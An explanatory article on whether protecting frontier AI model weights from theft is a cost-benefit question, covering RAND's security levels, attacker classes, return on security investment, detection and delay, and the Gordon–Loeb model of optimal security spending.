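# Is securing frontier AI model weights a cost-benefit question? Judging the return on security when some attacks succeed

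## Model weights, the people who might steal them, and the basic terms of security spending

Frontier models are AI models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend enormous sums training them. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. States with large intelligence services have good reasons to want a copy, and no known defence would keep them out for certain. The dispute over how to protect weights is therefore about money as well as engineering. People disagree about how much a developer should spend guarding something that a determined attacker may take anyway, and whether cost-benefit analysis can settle the question.

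### What the file holds

A language model starts training with weights that are close to random. The training program gives it a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Over trillions of words, these small shifts give the model its grasp of grammar, knowledge of facts, programming skill and other abilities. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights to shape the model's manner and which requests it refuses.

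A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. The American research organisation RAND, whose 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* gave the field its scale of security levels, assumed that frontier models already needed terabytes of storage and would grow much larger.

The size of the weights helps the defender, because moving terabytes out of a data centre takes time and creates unusual traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists size as one of the defender's two main advantages. The other is that a model server does predictable work and mostly sends out text, which is tiny by comparison. But customers expect to query the model an enormous number of times a day, so the developer has to keep the weights on machines that answer the public. Many of those machines use rented chips in shared data centres, according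 to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in a chip's memory, and the same file serves millions of requests without changing. A two-terabyte drive also fits in a pocket, so size offers little protection against somebody who can reach the hardware in person.

### What a copy gives a thief

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power, data and engineering. Anyone producing the same weights independently would have to pay for all of that and also know the developer's training methods. A thief who copies the weights file gets the product of that spending without paying for it.

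A later RAND study of trade secrets in AI, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes stolen weights from stolen training methods. Stolen weights give "immediate, deployable capability" because the thief can run and adapt the model without doing any research of their own. A stolen training method gives the thief nothing to run, but it can improve every model they build afterwards. Stealing the weights therefore gives the thief most of what the developer paid for in building that model, but only some of the know-how for the next one. A stolen copy also loses value once better models are on sale.

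The thief still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It did not expect the architecture to delay a thief for long, because the architecture contains far less information than the weights, many more employees have to know it, and an expert might work it out from the structure of the file.

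*CloakLM* describes a competitor's cost of serving a stolen model as negligible. That is fair compared with the cost of training, but it overstates what a small thief could do. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observed in a report on openly released models that large or heavily used ones tend to run in commercial data centres. A criminal with a few graphics cards could not offer a frontier model to millions of customers, though a state or a large company could.

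A developer can't control how a stolen copy of its model is used. Customers normally use a frontier model through the developer's servers, where the company can log requests, block some of them and close accounts. NTIA noted that running a model locally limits anyone's ability to monitor its use, and this would apply to a thief running a stolen copy. The copy would keep some safeguards, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests and that training is stored in the weights. But these safeguards are weak. *AI Security Priorities* cites research in which a fairly small number of further training examples removed them and left the model's abilities intact. A thief could then share the unrestricted version, and the developer would have no way to recall it.

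### Who might steal weights

RAND used interviews with security and AI experts to sort attackers by the people, time and money available for a single operation, and then to define five security levels by which of those operations a system should withstand.

| Level | What a system at this level should stop | Size of the operation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | One person, several days, $1,000 |
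| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking services | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

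Attackers' budgets rise a millionfold from the lowest level to the highest. From SL4 upwards, attackers also have a state's backing, with legal cover and the power to intercept communications. Insiders are hard to place on this scale. A disgruntled researcher has far fewer resources than a syndicate but may already have access to the weights. RAND grouped the two together because defending against either takes a similar investment.

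A criminal who steals weights wants something to sell or hold for ransom. A rival company or a state wants the model's capability, and perhaps to save years of work. Rivals can also copy part of a model's ability without stealing its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported a warning from three US security agencies that Chinese AI companies were distilling American models, which suggests that rivals do want these capabilities.

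The attackers in the table's lower classes may also grow stronger. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, expects less well-funded attackers to get increasing help from AI models. If that happens, defenders will have to do more each year to meet a security level defined by what one person can do in a few weeks.

At the start of December 2026, the two best-known developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were no higher than about the middle of the scale. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relayed a Financial Times report that security assessments placed both companies at or below SL3.

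RAND defines its security levels cautiously. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, and a system at SL5 is one for which someone could plausibly claim this. Even a developer that reached SL5 would face some chance of having its weights stolen.

### The vocabulary of security spending

Economists have words for deciding how much to pay for protection that may fail. A bicycle will do to introduce most of them.

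*Expected loss* is the probability of a successful attack multiplied by the damage it would do. A €500 bicycle with a one-in-ten chance of being stolen this year has an expected loss of €50.

*Return on security investment*, or ROSI, is the expected loss that a measure averts, minus its cost, divided by its cost:

ROSI = (expected loss averted − cost) ÷ cost

If a €20 lock cuts the chance of a €500 theft from ten per cent to two, the expected loss falls from €50 to €10. That €40 reduction is twice the lock's price, so the return is 100 per cent.

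*Residual risk* is the probability that an attack succeeds even with the defence in place, here the two per cent chance that somebody steals the bicycle despite the lock.

*Marginal benefit* is the benefit added by the next bit of spending. A second €20 lock that lowers the chance from two per cent to one averts only another €5, so it loses money, even though the two locks together avert €45 for €40 spent. *Measuring Return on Risk Reduction* (Stogner and Voicu, 2026) criticises ROSI, as companies commonly use it, for ignoring such diminishing returns, uncertainty, and the difference between money now and money later. The paper still finds ROSI good enough for small decisions with a quick payback.

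An *externality* is harm that falls on people other than the one who decides how much to spend on preventing it. A landlord who fits a cheap front-door lock saves money, but the tenants lose their belongings if a burglar gets in. A model's developer is in the landlord's position. If the weights are stolen, the developer loses some of its lead over competitors, while the victims of a cyberattack carried out with the stolen model may never have been its customers.

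An analyst therefore has to choose whose losses to include before calculating anything, and that choice can change the answer a great deal. *Introduction to Return on Security Investment* (2012), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives an example. One organisation puts the loss from a stolen laptop at €2,000, the cost of the machine. Another, which handles very sensitive information, puts the loss from the same theft at €100,000 because of the harm to its reputation and contracts.

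The last two terms distinguish losses by what happens after the first successful attack. A *repeatable loss* is new damage from each successful attack, as when every shoplifter takes another coat from a shop. An *irreversible loss* is damage that the first successful attack does in full and nobody can undo, as when a guest photographs a secret family recipe and posts it online.

ENISA's worked example of return on security investment (ROSI) deals with a repeatable loss. A company suffers five virus attacks a year at about €15,000 each, an expected loss of €75,000. Anti-virus software costing €25,000 a year should block 80 per cent of them, averting €60,000 in losses for a return of 140 per cent. The software is worthwhile even though one attack a year still gets through.

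The same numbers can give a different return if the kind of loss changes. Suppose the five attacks all aim at one secret worth €75,000, which the first success gives away entirely. If the software stops each attack with a probability of 80 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that it stops all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. It then averts about €24,600 of expected loss, slightly less than it costs, and the return falls from 140 per cent to just below zero. This drop depends on the outcomes being independent. If one weakness decides the outcome of all five attacks, so that the software stops either all of them or none, the company keeps its secret 80 per cent of the time and the return is again 140 per cent. The share of attacks that a defence blocks is therefore a poor guide to its value unless one also knows what kind of loss is at stake and how many attempts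 to expect.

Weights are much more like the recipe than the coats. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model that had leaked irreversibly. The comparison is imperfect, because a second thief can do further damage if the first keeps the copy secret, and a developer that loses one model can still protect its successor.

All these calculations need a probability and an estimated loss, and for rare disasters both are close to guesswork. ENISA reprints a warning about this from the security writer Bruce Schneier. He imagined a chlorine plant guarding against a terrorist attack that would do between $100 million and $10 billion in damage, with yearly odds between one in ten million and one in 100,000. The most the plant should spend on the risk is $10 a year using the low figures and $100,000 a year using the high ones, and Schneier argued that a manager could defend either budget. The theft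 of a frontier model by a state is more like the chlorine plant attack than the five viruses.

### Three questions in one

A developer can use RAND's levels to see roughly what it would take to stop a given class of attacker. RAND stated explicitly that the levels do not settle which class the developer ought to be able to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise leave that decision to each organisation's own priorities and cost-benefit analyses. But "is this a cost-benefit question?" combines three questions that may have different answers.

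Even if some attackers may succeed regardless, a developer should spend something on protecting weights if at least one measure prevents more expected loss than it costs. That condition is easy to meet. How much to spend depends on the marginal benefit, and therefore on how quickly risk falls as spending rises, which is much harder to know. A further question is whether the theft of some models would be so damaging that their developer should meet a fixed standard, such as SL4, regardless of cost, much as building codes require fire exits whether or not they pay for themselves.

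## The argument that a defence that sometimes fails can still be worth its cost

Some people who work in AI doubt that a developer should spend much on protecting its weights from states, because they expect a determined state to get them anyway. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2025) half-jokingly calls them "security doomers". He disagrees with them but finds their position reasonable, and he spends a good part of the essay making their case.

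### The case for giving up

An attacker needs to succeed only once and can choose among many ways in. A developer depends on constantly changing chips, code and data from many suppliers, and it can't be sure that no employee is a spy or under pressure from one. States can also spend heavily on an attack. Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and it worked even though Iran had secured the plant with great care.

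Defence also has drawbacks that the security budget doesn't show, mainly slower research. When Brundage wrote, no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a company that slowed itself down drastically with extreme security could lose the lead it was trying to protect, even if nothing was stolen.

The pessimist argues that a developer that spends modestly loses its weights to a state, while one that spends heavily falls behind its rivals and may lose the weights anyway. This argument assumes that a capable state will almost certainly succeed and that a defence that eventually fails has achieved nothing. Brundage mostly disputes the first assumption. The second can be checked by calculation, and the answer depends on the kind of loss.

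### Brundage's reply

Brundage suspects that guarding a large share of a company's training methods would cost too much, because an employee can remember a method and pass it on in a sentence or two. Weights are easier to guard because the file is large and hardly anyone needs a copy. Most of the company's own researchers, like its customers, can do their work by querying the model, so a developer can limit what leaves the data centre without cutting anyone off from the model. Brundage cites as precedents nuclear weapons and the private keys behind secure websites, which billions of people rely on but almost nobody handles.

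Limited access to the weights looks like a more durable advantage than their large file size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how a thief could compress the weights to steal them faster, but compression doesn't mean more people need access to them.

He would not secure every model this way either. Some do more good when their developers release them openly, and for others the inconvenience of the security would outweigh the risk. He wants the technology to exist for the models that need it, with each developer deciding how much convenience to give up for security.

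Brundage also thinks companies can make defence cheaper by sharing research, and he names two priorities. One is confidential computing, hardware features that protect data even while a chip is working on it. In early 2025 the available versions could not handle full-sized production models, and nobody had tested them enough to trust them against serious attackers. The other is a set of openly published designs for letting employees query and adjust a model without holding a copy of its weights. A company that pays for such work captures only part of the benefit, so Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to fund some of it. He admits that nobody knows how far costs would fall, but a measure that fails a cost-benefit test for one company now might pass once several companies have shared the cost of developing it.

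Finally, he sets the goal of making the weights cost much more to steal than an equivalent model would cost to train. This goal falls short of perfect security, but meeting it would leave a state that can build its own model with little reason to steal one.

That goal is more modest than perfect security but still demanding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. A system at RAND's SL4 should stop most operations costing up to $10 million, but SL4 gives no assurance against an operation costing $100 million. Brundage's goal therefore lies somewhere between SL4 and SL5, well above where OpenAI and Anthropic stood in December 2026. Each more expensive model also raises the amount that a theft would have to exceed in cost.

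### A positive return with failures included

Suppose that the theft of a model would do $2 billion of damage and has a 10 per cent chance of happening in any given year. These figures are invented. The expected loss is $200 million a year. Now suppose that a measure costing $40 million a year halves the chance to 5 per cent. It averts $100 million of expected loss:

ROSI = ($100 million − $40 million) ÷ $40 million = 150 per cent

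The measure is worth buying even though a thief still gets the weights in one year out of 20, on average. It would break even if it only cut the yearly chance of theft from 10 per cent to 8, since $40 million is 2 per cent of $2 billion.

A pessimist would object to the assumption that the measure halves the chance. If the whole 10 per cent comes from states, and the measure stops only criminals, it prevents nothing and the developer loses all $40 million. The example shows that an imperfect defence can be worth its cost, but only if it sometimes stops the attackers who are likely to come.

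The other weak point is the 10 per cent figure. If the yearly chance is really 1 per cent, halving it averts only $10 million, and the return falls to minus 75 per cent. We can't tell from the historical record which figure is closer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But if five developers had each faced an independent 10 per cent chance every year for three years, there would still have been a 21 per cent chance of no theft at all. The record also omits any theft that nobody noticed. A manager who wants a small security budget therefore only has to argue for the lower figure, as with Schneier's chlorine plant.

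### When one success is enough

The example gives each year a single probability of theft. In practice attackers can try repeatedly, so it matters a great deal whether each success does new damage. The table assumes ten independent attempts, each with the same chance of success.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Expected number of successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 89% |
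| 10% | 1 | 65% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10% |

The expected number of successes is the chance per attempt multiplied by ten. The last column is one minus the chance that all ten attempts fail. At 20 per cent per attempt, that is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent.

For a repeatable loss such as payment fraud, the expected number of successes is the right measure, because every fraud takes more money. A bank that cuts the success rate from 20 per cent to 10 can expect to lose half as much. For an irreversible loss such as the theft of model weights, the chance of at least one success matters more, because the first thief to copy the weights does most of the damage. Over ten independent attempts, the same cut in the success rate lowers that chance only from 89 per cent to 65, a reduction of about a quarter.

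A developer that has halved its attackers' success rate should still expect to lose the weights, so the pessimist is partly right. But that doesn't mean the money spent on security was wasted. With $2 billion at stake, cutting the chance of theft from 89 to 65 per cent averts about $480 million of expected loss.

The table also shows why judging security measures separately can mislead. Cutting the success rate from 20 per cent to 19 lowers the chance of losing the weights by 1.4 percentage points, while cutting it from 2 per cent to 1 lowers that chance by 8.7 points. When many attempts are coming, the first improvements achieve little because some other attempt will probably succeed, and later ones achieve much more. A developer might therefore reject each of several measures as poor value even though the whole set would pay for itself. Whether it does depends on how quickly the cost of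 each further point rises, which is covered by models of optimal spending.

Cutting the failure rate from 20 per cent to 1 per cent need not be twenty times as expensive, because an attacker usually has to get past several defences in the same attack. If each defence fails 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two defences let through 4 per cent of attempts and three let through 0.8 per cent. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success falls from 89 per cent with one defence to 34 per cent with two and 8 per cent with three. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) shows that, as a general rule, adding defences one at a time can offset exponential growth in the number of attacks. In one of his examples, ten defences that each fail 43 per cent of the time keep the chance of any breach in five attempts to about one in a thousand.

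All of this assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, and real attempts can depart from that in either direction. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, points out that today's mass attacks on any one target, such as those by self-copying programs called worms, typically all fail or all succeed, because every copy tries the same thing. Ten such attempts carry the same risk as one, so halving the chance that one succeeds halves the overall risk, even for an irreversible loss.

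A defence that sometimes fails is worth less against attackers who learn. If two defences each fail 2 per cent of the time, an attacker who has to start afresh after every failure needs about 2,500 attempts, on average, to get past both. In Lohn's model of learning, a defence stays broken once the attacker has beaten it, and about 98 attempts are enough. A state that assigns a large team to one target for several years is more like this learner than like a worm, so the table may overstate how well the defences would work. The figures for layered defences may also be too favourable, because a single trusted insider could get past several defences that look separate on paper.

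### Alarms and delays

A learning attacker needs time and many attempts, and each attempt gives the defender a chance to notice. Bejtlich (2009) made this point in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, replying to the saying that an intruder needs to succeed only once. He argued that the defender needs to spot only one sign of the intruder to start responding. A failed campaign may also reveal the attacker's techniques and equipment and make the next campaign harder, according to Lohn's companion paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025).

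Lohn's calculations show how much detection could strengthen a defence. He assumes 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5 per cent chance of detecting each attempt. When the defender detects an attacker, it removes them and repairs whatever they broke. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that any of them gets through is below 5 per cent. Doubling the detection rate lowers that chance to about one in 100 million.

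Under the same formula, the defence does much worse when attackers are hard to detect. If the chance of noticing an attempt is 1 per cent instead of 5, a single attacker gets through about 6 per cent of the time, and ten attackers have a 44 per cent chance that at least one of them does. Lohn offers his models as simplifications for building intuition, but they suggest that money spent on detection can have an enormous return if it works against very stealthy intruders, such as the best state services.

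A developer also has to detect the theft of weights before the file has left. After that, it can't limit the damage as a bank can by blocking a card when it discovers fraud. An alarm is therefore most useful when another defence slows the thief down and gives the developer time to respond.

*Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), a post on the security blog TaoSecurity, observes that intruders are harder to detect when they stay for less time and take less data, but that both limits also help the defender. Someone stealing emails can settle for a small amount of data, but someone stealing weights needs nearly the whole file and has to choose between taking it quickly and avoiding detection.

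*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* puts this choice in economic terms. A very fast theft may be over before anyone can react. One that takes days or weeks gives the developer's staff a chance to step in, and one that takes months or years may deliver a model that is no longer valuable. The paper proposes checking whether a server's answers are ones the model would have produced, which limits how much stolen data a thief could hide in them. It estimates that this would lengthen the covert theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days, at little extra cost. The tests used models of up to 30 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards, and the method covers only theft through the server's answers.

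One way to judge the value of a 200-day delay is to compare it with the time that models anyone can download take to catch up. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported in May 2026 that the best of these had trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a similar gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. A thief who needs 200 days ends up with a model worse than a free download if the gap is four months, but one still more than two months ahead if the gap is nine.

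The value of delay can also be measured in money. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, used an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $630 million four months later and $470 million after 200 days, so the longer delay would eliminate more than half of what the thief hoped to save.

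But if models lose their value this quickly, a theft does less damage. Delaying it denies the thief a saving that would have disappeared within a year or two anyway, and a loss estimate of $2 billion may be too high. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That is hard to reconcile with free models being only months behind, because any thief with enough computing power can start from the best of them. The warning is more plausible if the developer has kept the model for internal use, or if an intruder stays in the system and copies each new model as it appears.

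The value of delay also depends on what the thief wants to do. If a stolen model would be good at finding flaws in widely used software, a delay of a few months might let the owners of that software find and repair the flaws first, which would prevent some of the harm. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* makes a similar point about attacks timed for a crisis, where defenders may only have to hold out until the crisis is over. If the model would instead help with something nobody can prepare for, the same delay only postpones the harm.

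### Fewer attempts at a higher price

So far the number of attempts has stayed fixed at ten, but better security can also reduce how many people try. Suppose that criminals make eight of the ten attempts and states make two, and that every attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success. A measure that stops all the criminals but no states cuts the chance of at least one theft from 89 per cent to 36 per cent. Halving every attempt's chance of success would cut it only to 65 per cent. However, states are likely to be the stronger attackers. If each of their two attempts has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of a theft is still 75 per cent without the criminals. Keeping criminals out may still be worth the money, since they might sell the weights widely, while a state would keep them to itself.

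The cost of an attack also deters some attackers. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) describes an attacker's expected payoff as the probability of success multiplied by the value of the target, minus the cost of the attack. If a model is worth $1 billion to a thief and an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the attempt is worth making if it costs less than $100 million. Halving the chance of success lowers that limit to $50 million. The paper predicts that AI will help attackers by raising their success per dollar spent, so a developer may have to keep improving its defences just to keep the limit where it is.

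This formula also makes Brundage's goal look more attainable. A thief who pays $100 million for a 10 per cent chance of success pays an average of $1 billion per stolen model. A defence that fails one time in ten could therefore meet his standard, because a developer can make theft more expensive than training without making any single attempt cost $1 billion, as long as expensive attempts usually fail.

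*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) works out when a rational attacker would give up. In its model, attacker and defender race to find the same flaw in a system. The attacker stops looking once the product of the defender's rates of finding and repairing flaws reaches a threshold. The threshold rises in proportion to the target's value to the attacker and falls as attacks become more expensive. If the target is worth ten times as much, that product must be ten times as high, which a defender could achieve by finding flaws five times as fast and repairing them twice as fast. Even at 81 per cent of the threshold, the attacker's chance of success is down to 10 per cent.

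Partial defences can look worse in other models. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses the term "Price of Deterrence" for the defence spending above which a rational attacker doesn't attack. Below that level, a better defence can at first lead the attacker to spend more, because the target is still worth having but is harder to get. In the paper's illustration, where each side has 10 units at stake, the attacker's effort peaks when the defender has spent about 6.9.

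Making theft more expensive works best as a deterrent when the thief has another way to get a similar model. A state that could train an equivalent model itself, or get close enough through distillation, has no reason to spend more on theft than that would cost, unless it is in a hurry. A state that can't get enough advanced chips to train one may spend whatever the model is worth to it, though it would still need some chips to run the stolen copy. Ord argues that if developers improve their models mainly by having them do more computation on each task, running a stolen model at scale could cost far more than the thief saved on training.

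Even a state willing to spend any amount has a limited number of skilled people. An operation of the size RAND assigns to SL5 could occupy as many as 1,000 specialists for several years. If a developer's security forces a state to mount an operation on that scale, the state has to decide whether the weights matter more than the other targets those specialists could pursue.

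## Formal models of how much to spend on security

An imperfect defence can pay for itself, but a developer still has to decide whether to spend $10 million on it or $500 million. Much of the economic work on this question starts from a model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). The model is used to calculate how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan, against one threat over a single period.

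### The Gordon–Loeb model

The potential loss, L, is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one. Vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the firm adds nothing to its existing security. The expected loss before any extra spending is therefore vL. Spending an extra amount z lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds to S(z, v), which Gordon and Loeb call the security breach probability function.

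They made three assumptions about S. Information that can't be breached stays that way whatever the firm spends. If the firm spends nothing, the chance of a successful breach stays at v. Each further dollar lowers that chance by less than the dollar before it, and the chance approaches zero but never reaches it.

The firm wants to maximise the expected loss it averts, minus what it spends:

[v − S(z, v)] L − z

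This is greatest when one more dollar averts exactly one dollar of expected loss. If S_z is the rate at which S changes as spending rises, the best amount to spend, z*, satisfies

−S_z(z*, v) L = 1

If even the first dollar averts less than a dollar, the firm should spend nothing.

To get actual amounts, Gordon and Loeb needed formulas for S, and they tried two. They only numbered them, but the names "dividing" and "layered" describe what they do:

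Dividing formula: S = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β

Layered formula: S = v^(αz + 1)

In both formulas, α measures how much protection a dollar buys. In the dividing formula with β set to 1, if $10 million halves the risk, $20 million cuts it to a third and $90 million to a tenth. With the same α, each additional $10 million in the layered formula multiplies the risk by v, as if the firm had added another independent defence that fails as often as the first.

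### A case with numbers

Suppose that somebody is certain to try to steal a model, that the attempt would succeed half the time, and that the theft would do $2 billion of damage. Then v is 0.5, L is $2 billion and the expected loss is $1 billion. Suppose too that the dividing formula holds with β = 1 and α = 1 per $10 million. All these figures are invented. The best amount to spend is

z* = (√(αvL) − 1) ÷ α = (√100 − 1) × $10 million = $90 million

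| Spending | Chance of theft | Expected loss that remains | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| $10 million | 25% | $500 million | $510 million |
| $40 million | 10% | $200 million | $240 million |
| $90 million | 5% | $100 million | $190 million |
| $190 million | 2.5% | $50 million | $240 million |
| $490 million | 1% | $20 million | $510 million |

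The best policy leaves a 5 per cent risk of losing the weights. One in 20 developers that followed it perfectly would still lose their weights. That wouldn't show that those developers had spent too little, because cutting the risk to 1 per cent would cost another $400 million and avert only $80 million of expected loss.

ROSI is a poor guide to the size of the budget. It is 4,900 per cent at $10 million, 900 per cent at $90 million and 100 per cent at $490 million. A manager who chose the budget with the highest ROSI would spend much too little, while one who approved any budget with a positive ROSI would spend much too much. The right guide is the marginal benefit. Raising the budget from $90 million to $100 million costs another $10 million but averts only about $9 million more in losses, so it is not worthwhile.

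The right level of residual risk also depends on the size of the loss. If the theft would cause $50 billion of damage, perhaps because the developer counts harm to outsiders, the best budget rises to $490 million and the residual risk falls to 1 per cent. But Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets from their model, because they assumed a firm that cares only about average outcomes.

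### The 37 per cent ceiling

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, under either formula, optimal spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. In the example, that limit is $368 million. With β = 1, the limit is lower, at 25 per cent of the expected loss.

The ceiling exists because the best budget is small both when protection is cheap and effective, since a little removes most of the risk, and when it is expensive and ineffective, since it isn't worth buying. The next table keeps the example's expected loss at $1 billion and changes only the price of protection.

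| Cost of halving the risk once | Best spending | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $31 million | 1.6% |
| $10 million | $90 million | 5% |
| $100 million | $216 million | 16% |
| $250 million | $250 million | 25% |
| $1 billion | $0 | 50% |

Under the dividing formula, the best amount to spend is at most (β ÷ (β + 1))^(β + 1) of the expected loss. This limit is 25 per cent when β is 1 and rises towards 1/e, about 37 per cent, as β grows. Under the layered formula, the best amount to spend is ln(x) ÷ x of the expected loss, where x is −αvL ln v and ln is the natural logarithm. This share peaks at 1/e.

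A developer can't use this result to decide what to spend. In the table, the right budget ranges from nothing to $250 million, depending on a price that nobody has measured for model weights. The ceiling also assumes that security has no fixed costs. If the developer in the original example had to pay $300 million for a secure facility before any other spending had an effect, it would spend $390 million in total. That is above the ceiling, but the developer would still be $510 million better off than with no new security.

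### The pessimist's case as a formula

Under the layered formula, the best level of spending rises with vulnerability at first, then falls, eventually to zero. Gordon and Loeb concluded that a firm may do best to concentrate its spending on moderately vulnerable information and spend nothing on the most vulnerable. In their example, with $400,000 at stake, spending is worthwhile only if vulnerability is between about 10 and 70 per cent.

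This is close to what Brundage's "security doomers" believe about state attackers. If each layer of defence fails 99 per cent of the time, adding a second lowers the chance of theft from 99 per cent to 98, and the developer may have better uses for the money.

The point at which a defender should stop spending on security depends heavily on the stakes and on the price of each layer of protection. With $2 billion at stake and layers that cost $10 million each, spending stays worthwhile until attackers succeed about 99.5 per cent of the time. If a layer costs $500 million, the cut-off falls to about 70 per cent. A pessimist therefore has to show both that states usually get in and that another layer would cost too much for the little it would stop.

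The result also depends on the choice of formula. Under the dividing formula, the best spending never falls as vulnerability rises, because a given sum cuts the risk by the same proportion whatever its starting level. The layered formula assumes that every new layer is as leaky as the old ones, which is reasonable for a secret that could get out in many ways. Gordon and Loeb's example is the news that a firm wants to sell one of its businesses, which employees and business contacts could leak in so many ways that even mild secrecy may cost too much. Training methods are similar. The assumption fits weights less well, because a developer can replace a weak arrangement with a quite different one, such as removing almost everyone's access to the file.

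Gordon and Loeb also considered a risk that money can only partly remove, and they found that the ceiling still holds. Suppose that 30 percentage points of the example's 50 per cent risk come from states that no amount of spending would stop, and the other 20 come from attackers against whom security works as well as before. The best budget falls from $90 million to about $53 million, which is still more than half the original amount. Spending it cuts the total risk from 50 per cent to 33 per cent.

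### Exceptions to the ceiling

Gordon and Loeb left open whether their ceiling applied to every curve that met their assumptions. It doesn't. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, published a counterexample in 2006. He started from a case where a finite sum, b, buys complete security:

S = v(1 − z/b)^k, for spending below b

A higher k means that returns diminish more sharply. When k is just above 2, the best budget can approach 50 per cent of the expected loss. Willemson then explained how to reshape the far end of the curve so that the risk never reaches zero. The reshaped curve satisfies all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and gives the same best budget.

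He could push the share almost to 100 per cent by dropping a technical condition about how smoothly the curve bends, which allows k to be close to 1. If the risk falls almost in a straight line as spending rises, and $950 million would eliminate an expected loss of $1 billion, then each dollar averts slightly more than a dollar of loss and the firm should keep spending until almost no risk remains. The advice to leave a sizeable residual risk therefore depends on returns diminishing fairly quickly.

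Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, also from 2006. Hausken departed further from the original model by dropping the assumption of diminishing returns in some cases. In one of them, initial spending achieves little, further spending achieves much more, and returns diminish only after that. A small budget can then be worthless even though a large one is worth its cost.

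The 37 per cent rule is still useful despite these exceptions. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 follow-up on the model, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the rule to a large range of functions, and the counterexamples arise where Lelarge's assumptions fail. More fundamentally, Willemson saw no reason to think that any function in Gordon and Loeb's two families describes how vulnerability falls in a real system. In a later paper, *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, he argued that the original conditions also lack a rule for how the remaining vulnerability depends on the initial vulnerability.

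The choice of function matters a great deal. Keeping the example's figures for v, L and α, switching to the layered formula lowers the recommended spending from $90 million to $61 million and the residual risk from 5 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

### Several attempts on one secret

Gordon and Loeb's model has only one threat, but they briefly consider two in a footnote. They assume that a second breach does no further damage, since "once you're shot dead, additional threats are irrelevant". The loss from the first breach is then irreversible, which changes the shape of the curve.

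Suppose that the developer in the example faces ten independent attempts, as in the previous section's calculation, and that its spending lowers each attempt's chance of success by the dividing formula. With no new spending, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 99.9 per cent. The first $10 million halves each attempt's chance of success but lowers the overall chance of theft only to 94 per cent. The second $10 million lowers it to 84 per cent, nearly twice the reduction from the first. This violates Gordon and Loeb's assumption of diminishing returns, as Hausken's example does.

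The best budget in this case is about $283 million, three times as much as for a single attempt, and it leaves a 16 per cent chance of theft. In this example, more attempts raise both the best budget and the risk that remains after spending it.

### An attacker who responds

In the Gordon–Loeb model, the firm's spending has no effect on how many people attack or how hard they try. When the attacker also chooses how much to invest, as in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, the defender's best spending is usually well above the Gordon–Loeb figure. A small change in the system's initial vulnerability can also make the best spending jump, so a slightly wrong estimate of that vulnerability could produce a very different budget.

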